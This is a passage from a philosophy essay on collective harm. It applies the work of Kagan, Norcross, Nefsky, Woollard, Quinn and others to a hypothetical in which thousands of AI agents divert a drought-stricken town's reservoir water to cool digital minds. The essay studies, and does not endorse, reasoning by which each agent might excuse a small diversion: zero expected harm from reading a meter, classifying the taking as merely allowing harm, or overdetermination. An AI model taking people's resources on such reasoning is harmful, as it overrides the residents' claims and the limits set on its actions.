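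Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, replies that demand must eventually determine supply. He imagines a board meeting at a chicken company that still produces two billion birds a year after the number of Americans who eat chicken has fallen below a million. Since no company would do this, there must be thresholds somewhere, and buffers can only move them. Perhaps it would take 50,000 people, instead of 10,000, to cause the same reduction. Then each chicken you don't buy would save a fifth of a chicken in expectation. He adds that once buyers have used up the slack, less remains to absorb the next change.

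Norcross then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the figure is only a twentieth. A factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks, so a twentieth of its life is just over two days. He thinks only a moral monster would think the pleasure of eating one chicken outweighs two days of such suffering.

At the reservoir, a twentieth of a resident's daily water is half a litre, which is still far more than the twenty drops that an agent might claim to be taking. Norcross's point about slack also depends on whether the reserve tank refills. If rain refills it every night, 1,500 agents can divert every day and nobody will go thirsty. If it doesn't refill, 1,500 diversions on Monday leave room for only 500 more, and another 1,500 on Tuesday close ten standpipes. The agents that diverted on Monday used up the water that would have prevented the closures, though they might say that they did no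 harm.

Norcross's reply is less convincing when an agent knows it is nowhere near a threshold. He chose a twentieth as a figure far lower than his critics had justified, but Budolfson believes the true figure is often close to zero. If Budolfson is right about a particular supply chain, Norcross's example of two days in the life of a chicken doesn't help his argument there.

Chappell gives a better reply to this version of the objection in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). We can be confident that a threshold is far away only if other people's behaviour is stable or predictable. When social movements are urging people to eat less meat, someone who is thinking of doing so for moral reasons should suspect that many others may soon do the same. AI agents, which none of these authors discusses, may be even less predictable. An update to a widely used model could change thousands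 of agents' decisions overnight, and agents that run the same model may all choose alike. A year with few diversions would then be weak evidence about how many to expect tomorrow.

### Vague thresholds

Nefsky objects that a threshold may be so vague that no single act ever takes us across it. This dispute was hard to settle for pain, where it is unclear whether neighbouring states feel different, but it is easier to settle for butchers and standpipes.

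Kagan allows that the butcher might have no exact number in mind and order another crate when he sees that about 25 chickens have gone. Suppose he has never ordered by the 20th sale and has always ordered by the 30th. The probability that he has ordered rises from 0 to 1 over those ten sales, by an average of a tenth per sale. A buyer who raises the probability of an order by a tenth does expected harm, even if there is no fact about which number counts as "about 25". The same reasoning applies to an agent that diverts water when the waterworks has no fixed rule and a foreman closes a standpipe whenever the pressure looks low to him.

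Luck doesn't remove the threshold either, as Chappell argued about the kilovolt machine. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he also criticises people who say that a system is sensitive to large changes but not to small ones, since enough small changes make a large one.

Gunnemyr doubted only whether crossing a threshold must make a perceptible difference, and a closed standpipe certainly does.

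### Tiny chances and small sure gains

Even if every act carries some expected harm, a small but certain benefit might outweigh it. Nefsky makes this point in a survey article, using a variant of Parfit's torturers that *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* quotes. A thousand people each turn a switch on one victim's machine, and the expected harm of each turn is a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain. Each torturer gets a nice back massage for taking part. The massage is a clear benefit, so each torturer seems to act acceptably.

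Chappell replies that a tiny increase in pain can be a serious harm if it lasts for decades, and that it may matter more because the victim is so badly off. If the massages are worth more in total than the agony, he thinks the example raises the question of whether many small benefits can outweigh one person's terrible suffering, which is separate from whether each torturer makes a difference. The same question would arise if a single torturer turned all the switches and then handed out a thousand massages. He seems to be right, and the reservoir case raises the same question if digital minds gain more than the residents lose.

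Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, use the example of a burger chain. An average steer gives 570 pounds of usable beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers. If we ignore waste, each burger a customer buys has a 1 in 4,560 chance of causing the slaughter of another steer, however many customers the chain has. Someone who eats one every Friday for thirty years will probably never make a difference. With chicken sandwiches the chance would be around a half or a third, since one chicken feeds only two or three people. Aylsworth and Pham find it strange that so much should depend on the size of the animal, and note that a growth hormone that made steers heavier would make eating a burger less wrong.

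This seems less strange given that a burger is a very small part of a steer. The expected harm is small because each customer's lunch requires very little slaughter. At the reservoir, each diversion takes as much water as one resident needs for a day. Larger standpipes wouldn't change the expected harm of a diversion. If each standpipe served 1,000 people and closed after 1,000 diversions, an agent would be ten times less likely to close one but would cut off ten times as many people if it did.

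Aylsworth and Pham also argue that people accept tiny risks of terrible harm all the time. The average American driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a car accident in the next month, and most people drive anyway. But an agent that knows nothing about the others has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving 100 people without water each day it diverts, and few of us would drive to the shops if the risk were that high.

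Whether a chance is small enough to ignore depends on how bad the outcome would be. Norcross remembers a physicist on television reassuring viewers that the chance of a new particle collider destroying the Earth was no more than about one in ten million. With seven billion people alive, that is up to about 700 expected deaths. Others later told Norcross that the physicist's estimate was wildly off and that there was no reason to assign the disaster any probability above zero, which is a very different claim from saying that the chance is tiny.

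### Does this condemn too much?

Nefsky argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that appeals to expected harm face a dilemma. In one example, Ms. Lavish has an indoor pool, travels constantly and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, walks or cycles almost everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods to go hiking. Intuitively, only Ms. Lavish acts wrongly.

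The expected harm of a single drive may be too small to make either Ms. Lavish's or Ms. Green's trip wrong. Budolfson argues that if one car trip pushes emissions past a dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have done so a moment later anyway. Nefsky thinks a trip still has a tiny chance of making a difference, since global emissions might peak exactly at a threshold, but doubts that this is enough to outweigh Ms. Lavish's enjoyment. If the expected harm is instead large enough to make a Sunday drive wrong, then Ms. Green also acts wrongly if her trip to the woods burns the same amount of fuel and gives her the same pleasure. Nefsky thinks it would be better to say that each person must keep their emissions low enough over time, which allows Ms. Green to drive to an occasional hike.

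One agent might divert 10 litres every day, and another might divert 10 litres once a year. On the expected harm view, the second agent's single diversion is as bad as any one of the first agent's.

This is much easier to accept than criticism of Ms. Green. Nefsky concedes that if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, forbidding even rare drives wouldn't be too demanding. A 1 in 100 chance of leaving 100 people without water fits that description.

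Nye, Youngman and Williams's *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (2024) argues that there are good replies to both sides of the dilemma. It also cites Asker's *The problem of collective impact* (2023) for the view that Nefsky's own positive account faces a similar dilemma. Its main claim is that any theory about taking part in collective efforts has to make our reasons proportional to the expected benefits. Otherwise the theory can't explain why helping to organise a union is a better use of an afternoon than arguing with hostile strangers online.

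They add that people who believe in constraints can accept this too, since reasons against harming people may be stronger than reasons to help them. This matters for the residents, whose protection may depend on a constraint. A constraint against harming people would be of little use if it allowed someone to fire a revolver with one loaded chamber at another person. If the constraint also covers risks, an agent that doesn't know how many others will divert has to justify an expected loss of one resident's daily water, rather than a loss of twenty drops for each resident.

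### An agent that reads the meter

All of this assumes that the agent is uncertain, and Kagan describes a case where it isn't. Suppose you have reliable information that your butcher orders more chickens only when sales reach an exact multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. Your purchase would bring the total to 67 and make no difference to any chicken. The expected harm is zero, and since you will enjoy your dinner, the expected value of buying the chicken is positive. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection, unless your purchase encourages other people to eat chickens.

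Norcross makes the same concession about a case from John Harris and Richard Galvin, in which someone buys the last chicken sandwich at a Wendy's seconds before closing time. If you knew for certain that this would not affect how many chickens anybody raises, their welfare would give you no reason not to buy the sandwich. But to be certain, you would have to rule out every effect on the restaurant's records, other people and your own future habits. Norcross is pretty sure he has never been in such a situation.

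Human shoppers don't get phone calls like this, but AI agents might often have the equivalent information. An agent that controls a valve could have a live meter on the reservoir and a log of what the other agents are about to do. Kagan and Norcross regard such cases as rare exceptions and don't consider that they could be routine for AI agents.

The meter would have to be good, though. Suppose the waterworks decides at midnight how many standpipes to close, based on the day's total. An agent that reads 6,049 at noon knows how many agents have diverted so far, but not the final figure. If it knows only that the total will be between 6,001 and 6,100, its chance of closing a standpipe is 1 in 100, the same as if it knew nothing. If it knows that the total will be between 6,010 and 6,090, the chance is zero. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this second forecast is worthless, the agent's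 expected harm is 1 per cent of what it would be without the meter, or 100 millilitres of somebody's water. That is still a harm, though a benefit to digital minds might outweigh it.

Good information can also protect the town. Suppose the waterworks closes a standpipe as soon as the hundredth diversion happens, and the agents act one at a time. Then the meter works like the butcher's light. Ninety-nine agents see green and take their 10 litres, which the small tank replaces. The next agent sees yellow and knows that it would be cutting off 100 people. If it and every later agent refuse, nobody goes without water. The expected harm view is right about what each agent should do here, as long as no agent ignores the yellow light.

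The hard case is when every agent knows in advance that exactly 6,050 of them will divert. Sixty standpipes close, and 6,000 people have nothing to drink. If any one agent had held back, 6,049 would have diverted and sixty standpipes would still have closed, so each agent's expected harm is zero. If the agents knew instead that all 10,000 of them would divert, each would be responsible for a great deal, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 and any one of them could have kept a standpipe open by holding back. It is hard to believe that the agents' guilt depends on whether the number who divert is a multiple of 100.

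Someone could also exploit this reasoning by ensuring that no single act has an effect. Budolfson points out that factory farmers could breed and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase affected production. On a consequentialist view, buying their meat would then be fine because they had become more cruel. An operator who wanted the town's water could do something similar by recruiting fifty more agents than a multiple of one hundred and sending each an accurate count every morning.

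An agent that knows the count may still be able to prevent harm by persuading others to hold back. If 51 of the 6,050 agents held back together, only 5,999 would divert and 100 people would keep their water. So an agent that can message the others has a reason to look for fifty willing to join it, and the expected benefit of trying may be large. But if it knows that nobody will listen, this reason disappears too. Venkatesh adds that if an agent knows another would act in its place, expected harm gives it no reason to hold back, however large the effect of the act itself.

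Kagan's argument seems to give an agent in this position no further reason not to divert. One could accept that its diversion is permissible. Nye and colleagues discuss an example of Nefsky's that gives this view some support. Three people find two starving hikers next to a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, one has a $10 bill and one has only a quarter. The quarter can't help buy a bar, so its owner seems to have little reason to put it in. If we have little reason to contribute when doing so can't help, perhaps we also have little reason to avoid adding to a harm that is certain to happen anyway.

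But the quarter buys no part of any granola bar, whereas the agent's 10 litres are part of the water the residents went without. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, holds that we should first explain how an individual's act can matter to the outcome, and that other moral considerations can build on that explanation. Nye and colleagues note that Nefsky treats cases where the outcome is already settled as a separate problem. An agent with a perfect meter is in such a case, and it would need a different kind of reason to leave the water alone.

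Chignell's *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* describes two consumers who disagree about whether there are reasons to avoid factory-farmed meat even if doing so makes almost no difference. Oppy, a consequentialist, avoided the meat until he learned how little the supply chain responds to any one customer, and he now buys it without guilt. Hope knows the same facts but still thinks buying it is wrong. Her reasons might be that she would be complicit in the farming, that a decent person wouldn't benefit from it, or that she would be a joint cause of the suffering even if it would have happened without her. She often finds it hard to keep abstaining. An agent that cares only about expected harm will reason like Oppy once it can measure accurately how little harm its own diversion would do.

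## Is a small diversion a case of doing harm or of allowing it?

If diverting 10 litres from the town counts as doing harm rather than allowing it, an agent may face a constraint against the diversion even when its meter shows no expected harm.

In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) separates whether an act does or allows harm from whether it makes a difference. In her view, behaviour can count as harming because it either makes a difference to a harm or contributes causally to one. Doing and allowing can make exactly the same difference, and the distinction between them lies in the kind of contribution. I assume for now that every agent contributes to the residents' loss, though a diversion may not be a cause at all if the drought would have happened without it.

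An agent could contribute in at least three ways.

- In the valve case, the agent opens a valve and 10 litres of the residents' water flow to the cooling system.
- In the top-up case, the town's springs have failed and the agents have kept the reservoir full from wells of their own, each pumping in 10 litres a day. Now the agent sends its 10 litres to the cooling system instead.
- In the timer case, the agent set an automatic diversion last week, which takes 10 litres of the residents' water every day at noon. This morning the agent could cancel it, and doesn't.

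In all three cases the residents lose the same amounts as before. Philosophers developed the main accounts of doing and allowing with human beings in mind, so applying them to these cases goes beyond what they wrote.

### Four ways to draw the line

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events. An agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by forbearing to prevent the sequence, or by enabling it, which means removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. Foot didn't think that doing harm always requires taking action. She noted that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

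Warren Quinn held that you do harm if your most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow it if your most direct contribution is a failure to act. The rescuer who drives past Charlie is acting, but his driving contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why he didn't stop. His most direct contribution is the failure to help, so he allows the death.

Jonathan Bennett drew a similar distinction by comparing the ways you could have moved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, you are positively relevant to it, which is his counterpart of doing. If most of them would have led to it, you are negatively relevant, which is his counterpart of allowing. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, since few of the things he might have done would have killed it. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car is negatively relevant, since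 almost anything else he might have done would also have left it there.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, develops Foot's account by separating the facts that make up a harmful sequence from the facts that are only background conditions for it. When a boulder crushes someone, the fact that it rolled down the hill is part of the sequence. The fact that no wall stood in its way is a background condition. Woollard uses "substantial" for facts that are suited to be part of a sequence. The main kind are positive facts, which tell us that something is the case. An agent does harm if and only if a relevant fact about its behaviour meets two conditions:

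1. The fact is substantial, or substantial relative to this harm.
2. The fact doesn't contribute to the harm solely through another fact that is neither.

The absence of a barrier is a negative fact and normally a background condition, but it becomes substantial relative to a harm if the barrier belonged to the victim. Suppose Victor is trapped in the path of a boulder that a parked car would stop. Bob needs to get to a hospital, so he drives the car away and the boulder hits Victor. Bob does the harm if the car is Victor's, but merely allows it if the car is Bob's own.

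### Opening a valve

On Quinn's account, the valve case is one of doing harm, because the agent's most direct contribution is an action. Many AI agents have no body to move, but Bennett's account gives the same result if we count the commands an agent could send instead, since most of them would leave the valve shut.

But Bennett's verdict depends on how the controls happen to work. Quinn imagined a man, Henry, whose slightest movement will set off a fatal explosion. If Henry waves an arm, he is only negatively relevant to the death on Bennett's test, because almost any movement would have caused it. Yet Henry plainly kills the victim. Likewise, if an engineer wired the reservoir so that every command but one opened the valve, an agent that sent one of those commands would, on Bennett's test, merely allow the loss.

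Foot's account is harder to apply. The residents would die of thirst, which no agent starts, because bodies lose water all the time. Drinking keeps that loss from becoming dangerous, so the town's water is an obstacle to a process that is already running, and an agent that drains it removes the obstacle. Foot classed removing such an obstacle as enabling, which is a way of allowing harm.

Samuel Rickless argues that removing an obstacle is always allowing. He thinks that even a passer-by who pulls a safety net from under one falling person to catch five others merely allows the one to die. Someone who agreed with him could say the same about an agent that moves water from the residents to a larger number of digital minds.

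This can't be right as it stands, because many clear cases of killing work by removing an obstacle. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet in essentially this way. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, makes a related point about stabbing someone in the heart, which kills by cutting off blood to the brain.

On Woollard's account, the agent does harm because the water belongs to the residents, which makes its absence from their taps substantial relative to their thirst. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests that Foot could agree, by treating the removal of a victim's own barrier as sustaining the sequence that leads to harm.

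Whether the diversion does harm or allows it therefore depends on the stipulation that the residents own the water. If the agents owned the reservoir, opening the same valve would only allow harm, and the same seems to hold if nobody owned the water. Blair describes a case in which someone removes a rock that would have stopped a runaway car. On Woollard's account, he merely allows the driver's death unless the rock belonged to the driver or the driver had some other claim to it.

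### Stopping the top-up

Quinn described a helpful man who usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man allows the death but doesn't kill the neighbour. Quinn offered the case as a problem for Foot, since it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers that the harmful sequence needn't have begun before the agent acted, as long as it is suitably independent of what the agent does.

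An agent that stops topping up the reservoir is like the helpful man, and on all four accounts it merely allows the loss, though on Quinn's account this depends on how it stops. If the pump needs a new command every day, the agent can stop by doing nothing, but if the pump runs until someone switches it off, the agent has to act, and its most direct contribution to the loss is an action. Quinn said that withdrawals of aid might need "special amendments", but he never supplied them.

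Engineers can often choose whether a software process continues until cancelled or lapses unless renewed, and it would be strange if the agent's moral position depended on that choice. Woollard avoids this problem. In one of her examples, the interest on somebody's bank account goes to an impoverished village every month, and the villagers have relied on it for food for over a year. If the owner withdraws the money, she merely allows harm, because the money is hers.

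Jeff McMahan held that removing a barrier to harm counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs further contributions from the agent or isn't yet working. The 10 litres that an agent pumped into the reservoir yesterday are already there and need nothing more, so the agent does harm if it takes them back. It does not do harm by pumping nothing today.

In practice the wells would probably belong to the agents' operator. McMahan accepted that one agent can act on another's behalf, so an AI agent could presumably withhold its operator's water and still merely allow the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Woollard's view that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions that don't yet exist.

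### A diversion on a timer

In the timer case, the agent does nothing this morning. By Bennett's test, it allows today's loss, because almost every command it could send would leave the diversion running.

Quinn thought that you can kill someone by failing to stop an object, if you leave it going because you want it to do what it is doing. Suppose you are on a train heading towards someone tied to the track, and you could stop it but don't, because you want it to take you to your destination. Quinn believed that you kill the person. If you left the train running for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, you would only allow the death. By this reasoning, an agent that leaves the timer on because it wants the water to reach the digital minds does harm, and an agent that leaves it on because it is busy elsewhere only allows harm.

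Foot said that a sequence we merely allow to continue is "something that did not start by our agency". The agent started this sequence, so on her account it seems to do harm rather than allow it.

Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, discusses cases like this as "letting oneself do harm." In the standard example, you poison a teapot in the morning, and your victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless you warn him. Failing to warn him doesn't itself kill him, but it allows your earlier act to become a killing.

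Two variants of the case suggest different answers. If you can either warn your victim or save two strangers from drowning, it seems you should warn your victim, which makes failing to warn look like doing harm. But if two people are about to drink the tea, and you can reach them only by running over a stranger trapped on the road, it seems you must not run over the stranger, which makes failing to warn look more like allowing harm. Unruh concludes that letting oneself do harm is an unusual kind of allowing, harder to justify than merely allowing harm but easier to justify than doing it. She attributes this to our special obligations to people we have wronged, or will foreseeably wrong, by putting them at risk.

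On this view, an agent that can either cancel its own timer or mend two equally large leaks that it did not cause should cancel the timer. But it may not drain a neighbouring town's reservoir to replace the water its timer has taken.

The agent may have set the timer innocently, say in a wet year when the town had water to spare. Unruh considers someone who poisons a pot of tea through no fault of their own, because one of the victims had mislabelled the sugar jar. She thinks the poisoner should still hurry back to the teapot on learning of the mistake. So an agent that hears of a drought can't ignore its old timer just because it was harmless when set. Unruh adds that if we ought to reverse our wrong decisions, it also seems plausible that we ought not to make ourselves unable to reverse them. That would count against setting a timer that nobody can cancel.

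One of Unruh's two conditions on who can let itself do harm is that the agent's behaviour must be able to make a difference to the outcome. She says one person presumably can't perceptibly change total carbon dioxide emissions, but the signatories of the Kyoto Protocol can. By that standard, perhaps only the 10,000 agents together could let themselves dry out the town. This seems too strict, and it is in tension with Unruh's view in her thesis that causal contribution can be enough for harming.

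The agent must also be the one that acted earlier. A city council that bought faulty railway switches years ago lets itself do harm if it fails to replace them, while a pressure group that fails to lobby for new ones only allows harm. An AI agent often stops running when its task ends. If a different agent finds the timer and leaves it on, that agent only allows harm, like the pressure group, unless copies of one model count as a single agent.

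The table compares an agent that takes the town's whole daily supply with one that takes a ten-thousandth of it while every other agent does the same.

| Account | Amount taken | Opens a valve | Stops topping up | Leaves its timer running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | 100,000 litres | Doing, if removing the victims' own barrier sustains the sequence | Allowing | Doing |
| Foot | 10 litres | The same | The same | The same |
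| Quinn | 100,000 litres | Doing | Allowing, unless it must act to stop | Doing if it wants the water to arrive, otherwise allowing |
| Quinn | 10 litres | The same | The same | The same |
| Bennett | 100,000 litres | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Bennett | 10 litres | Doing, for the millilitre; neither, for the drought | Allowing, for the millilitre; neither, for the drought | Allowing, for the millilitre; neither, for the drought |
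| Woollard, with Unruh's addition | 100,000 litres | Doing | Allowing | Letting itself do harm |
| Woollard, with Unruh's addition | 10 litres | The same | The same | The same |

The size of a diversion matters only on Bennett's account. If 9,999 other agents are diverting water, no command that one agent could send would prevent the drought, so counting its alternatives can't show whether it did the harm or allowed it. The other accounts concern how an agent's conduct is connected to a loss, and a small diversion can be connected in the same way as a large one.

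### Does one part in 10,000 count?

Woollard doesn't use "substantial" to mean large, and nothing in her definition excludes a very small contribution. It is a positive fact that the agent opened a valve, whether 10 litres or a single drop flowed out.

Woollard excludes harms that depend on a series of unlikely coincidences or come about wholly through someone else's independent will. Whether the town goes dry depends on what the other agents decide, but one agent removes its 10 litres from the reservoir whatever the others do. So this exclusion doesn't seem to excuse the agent either.

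Size matters more when we ask whether the diversion is permissible. For Woollard, an agent imposes on me if its behaviour leads, through a chain of substantial facts, to an effect on what belongs to me, harmful or not. An agent that takes a millilitre from each resident therefore imposes on all of them, even if nobody is worse off. But the protection against imposition isn't absolute. In Woollard's example, my ears still belong to me even if other people may speak without worrying about the tiny vibrations they cause in my eardrums.

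Perhaps taking a millilitre is a permissible exception, like making someone's eardrum vibrate by talking. But Woollard requires that exceptions have a good reason and be limited enough that the thing still counts as mine. Everyone in a town can use the permission to talk and people's ears will still work, but if 10,000 agents use a permission to take a millilitre from each resident, the residents have no water left. An agent could reply that it wants the exception only for itself, so the water would still count as the residents'. It would then need a reason that doesn't apply equally to the other 9,999 agents, and in the reservoir case it has none.

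### Can the line carry moral weight?

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan challenged defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm to find a line that matches our intuitions and matters morally. One candidate is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. This works for the simplest reservoir cases. Without the agent, the reservoir would hold 10 more litres in the valve case, while in the top-up case the agent's 10 litres would never have been there.

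In Kagan's counterexample, a king's youngest son squanders his inheritance, begs his elder brother, the new king, for food, and starves when his brother refuses. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and not starved. Yet the elder brother merely allows him to starve.

We could ask instead what would have happened if the agent had been absent. Frances Howard-Snyder replies with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home ill, his colleague Hans would have done exactly the same, yet Franz clearly does harm. This problem would arise routinely with AI agents, since an operator can often replace one copy of a model with another.

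Kagan considers one more refinement, asking whether the harm would have occurred if the agent hadn't reacted as it did. But when I watch Maude drown, she would have lived if I hadn't refused to save her. By this test I do her harm, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* proposes asking whether the relevant fact about an agent's behaviour would have been true without the agent, instead of whether the harm would have occurred. If the agent had never existed, it would not be true that it opened a valve, but it would still be true that it didn't pump any water. Both answers stay the same even if another agent was waiting to take over. This test separates action from inaction, but we still need to know who owns the water to classify the removal of a barrier.

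Bennett thought that his own distinction between doing and allowing harm didn't matter morally. He explained our intuition that doing harm is worse by the fact that harms we do are usually easier to avoid than harms we allow. He believed that if the two are equally hard to avoid, neither is worse. At the reservoir, the digital minds have to give up 10 litres to avoid the loss in every case, so Bennett would presumably think it just as bad to stop topping up as to open a valve.

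In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, Woollard (2010) gives an indirect defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, meant to work even where Bennett draws the line. People can't attend to every foreseeable result of their actions, but they should notice the harms that stand out. A harm stands out if it would happen if they went ahead and wouldn't happen otherwise. Harms that people do as a side effect generally fit this description, unlike those they allow as a side effect. So someone who does harm has normally failed to pay proper attention. This argument is much weaker for small diversions by AI agents. The drought will happen whether or not one agent opens its valve, so it doesn't stand out. And an agent that can check thousands of consequences before it acts has less excuse for overlooking the harm it allows.

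Woollard's direct defence in *If This Is My Body* is more promising. She builds on Quinn's argument about ownership, adding that nothing really belongs to me unless I may also keep it when someone else needs it more. This explains why the agents may not take the residents' water and why they needn't pump their own water into the town forever, though they may still have some duty to help. Blair reports that Woollard requires people to make substantial one-off sacrifices for strangers in emergencies they are personally involved in, and smaller regular contributions to meet ongoing need.

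Timothy Hall, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, treats denying people a resource as a separate category. He thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, and that constraints on it don't come from the personal rights that exist before politics. If he is right, the residents' protection might depend entirely on the rules that give them the reservoir, and a legislature could change those rules to transfer the water to digital minds. Woollard would resist this because she uses "belonging" to mean a moral relation that the law doesn't settle.

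Even if the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters, allowing harm can be as bad as doing it. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do so but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn answered that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that allowing it without justification can be just as wicked as doing it without justification. An agent that stopped topping up the reservoir because it wanted the residents to go thirsty would be like Jones.

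### The mixed fleet

Suppose half of the town's daily water comes from its own springs and half from wells that belong to an operator. The operator runs all 10,000 agents. It has 5,000 of them open valves that divert the spring water and the other 5,000 stop pumping from the wells. Each group's actions reduce each resident's supply by 5 litres a day. The residents could have got by on 5 litres, but now they have no water.

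On Foot's and Woollard's accounts, one harm can involve both doing and allowing. If a boulder crushes someone, whoever pushed it does harm, while anyone who let it pass when they could have blocked it merely allows harm. So each agent that opens a valve does harm, and each agent that stops pumping allows it. The operator does harm, because on Woollard's account someone merely allows harm only if every relevant fact about their behaviour is a background condition.

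Oddly, this implies that if 9,999 agents stopped pumping and one opened a valve, the operator would still count as doing the harm, though it would have taken only a millilitre of each resident's own water. It seems better to divide the loss and say that the operator does harm by taking the one millilitre and only allows the rest of the loss.

But the harm of thirst is harder to divide than the water, because in the mixed fleet neither loss of 5 litres would have been very serious without the other. Kagan objected to the assumption that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its features, and we can ask why we should add those effects rather than, say, multiply them. He was writing about single acts, but the question seems to apply equally to a fleet.

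On Quinn's account, whether the operator does or allows harm depends on its most direct contribution to the drought. One contribution is more direct than another if the second explains the harm only through the first. Opening the valves and stopping the pumps don't explain each other, so neither is more direct, and Quinn's account doesn't settle whether the operator does or allows harm.

Bennett's test can count the whole as doing harm when it counts each part as merely allowing harm. Suppose that all the water comes from the operator's wells, and that one in a hundred of the commands available to each agent would keep its pump running. If every agent stops pumping, each merely allows the loss of its own 10 litres. But in nearly all the combinations of commands that the operator could give its 10,000 agents, about 100 agents keep pumping and each resident gets about 100 millilitres. Almost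 no combination leaves the residents with nothing, so the operator does that harm. Nearly every combination leaves them with too little to live on, so the operator merely allows that harm. It is hard to believe that this difference matters.

On Woollard's account, large numbers alone can't turn allowing harm into doing harm. If each agent only withholds its operator's water, then all of them together do only that. A contract could change this. Blair notes that for Woollard a barrier needn't belong to the victim if he has a claim to it that isn't based on need. Suppose the operator has promised the town a full reservoir but nothing about any particular pump. The residents then have a claim to the whole supply but not to any one agent's 10 litres. If all the pumps stop, the operator does harm, even though each agent on its own might seem only to allow it.

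Surprise might have a similar effect. According to Blair, Woollard also counts a negative fact as substantial if it is contrary to what people normally take for granted, which is how she explains the actor who fails to turn up. One idle pump would surprise nobody, but 10,000 on the same morning would be a shock. So the stoppage of the whole fleet might count as doing harm even though no single stoppage does. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends, since Woollard says that the owner who withdraws the village's income merely allows harm, however long the villagers have lived on it. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, argues that the classification always reflects people's expectations and norms, and that sometimes there is no fact about where the line falls.

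Blair objects to relying on expectations because terrible things can become normal. He imagines a war zone where people are used to bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. On Woollard's account, someone who set off another one would seem merely to allow the resulting deaths, because the lack of oxygen would no longer be surprising. Similarly, an operator that shut off its pumps every few weeks might eventually count as merely allowing the droughts, even though it counted as causing the first ones. A contract protects the residents better, because they keep their claim to the water even if the operator repeatedly breaks its promise.

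## Does an agent cause a loss that would have happened without it?

Accounts of doing and allowing harm distinguish the ways an agent can contribute to a loss, but they don't settle whether it contributes at all if the loss would have happened without it. An agent breaks a constraint on doing harm only if it harms someone, so an agent could accept the constraint and still claim never to have broken it.

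In the original reservoir case, an agent that holds back leaves each resident with 1 millilitre. With different plumbing, one agent holding back would make no difference at all. Suppose the reservoir is larger, and a pump sends every resident 10 litres each morning. A float switch turns the pump off for the day once the reservoir has lost 60,000 litres, which takes 6,000 diversions. Rain refills the reservoir by the following night, so a diversion has no effect on later days. One night all 10,000 agents divert 10 litres each, and in the morning nobody in the town has any water.

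### The but-for test

The usual test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without the act. If a driver hits a pedestrian who would otherwise have walked home unhurt, the driver caused the injury. Step 4 of the inefficacy argument applies the same test to harm, so that an act harms a person only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

By this test, no agent caused the drought. If any one diversion were removed, 9,999 would remain, far more than it takes to trip the switch. The residents would have kept their water only if at least 4,001 agents had held back. A loss like this is overdetermined, meaning that removing any one of the acts that produced it would not have prevented it.

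If exactly 6,000 agents had diverted, each would have been a but-for cause of the whole drought. With 6,001, none would be, so the but-for test has the strange result that adding a wrongdoer clears everyone.

Crowe's *'It Makes No Difference What We Do'* (2021) gives a starker case. David wants to shoot an enemy without being responsible, so he waits until somebody else takes aim at the same man, then fires at the same moment as the other shooter. If either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shooter is a but-for cause of the death. But somebody killed the man, and David plausibly did.

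The but-for test can also pick out people who seem barely responsible. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, imagines that my noise helps provoke an assault that would not have happened if I had been quieter. I am a but-for cause of the assault, though the attacker is mainly responsible. Cullity concludes that what others can ask of me depends on my degree of responsibility, the expected harm, and how much of a burden it would be for me to avoid it.

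One could still accept the but-for verdict on the reservoir. Barry and Øverland discuss this sceptical view in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* with the example of Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises and Robinson drowns. Fifty loads or fewer would have been enough to drown him, and Tom knows it. The sceptic says that Robinson's fate gives Tom no reason to keep his waste out of the lake.

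The sceptic can also explain why Tom's conduct looks wrong. We associate filling lakes with drowning people, and the association stays with us even when it no longer applies. We are also rarely as certain as Tom that our acts make no difference.

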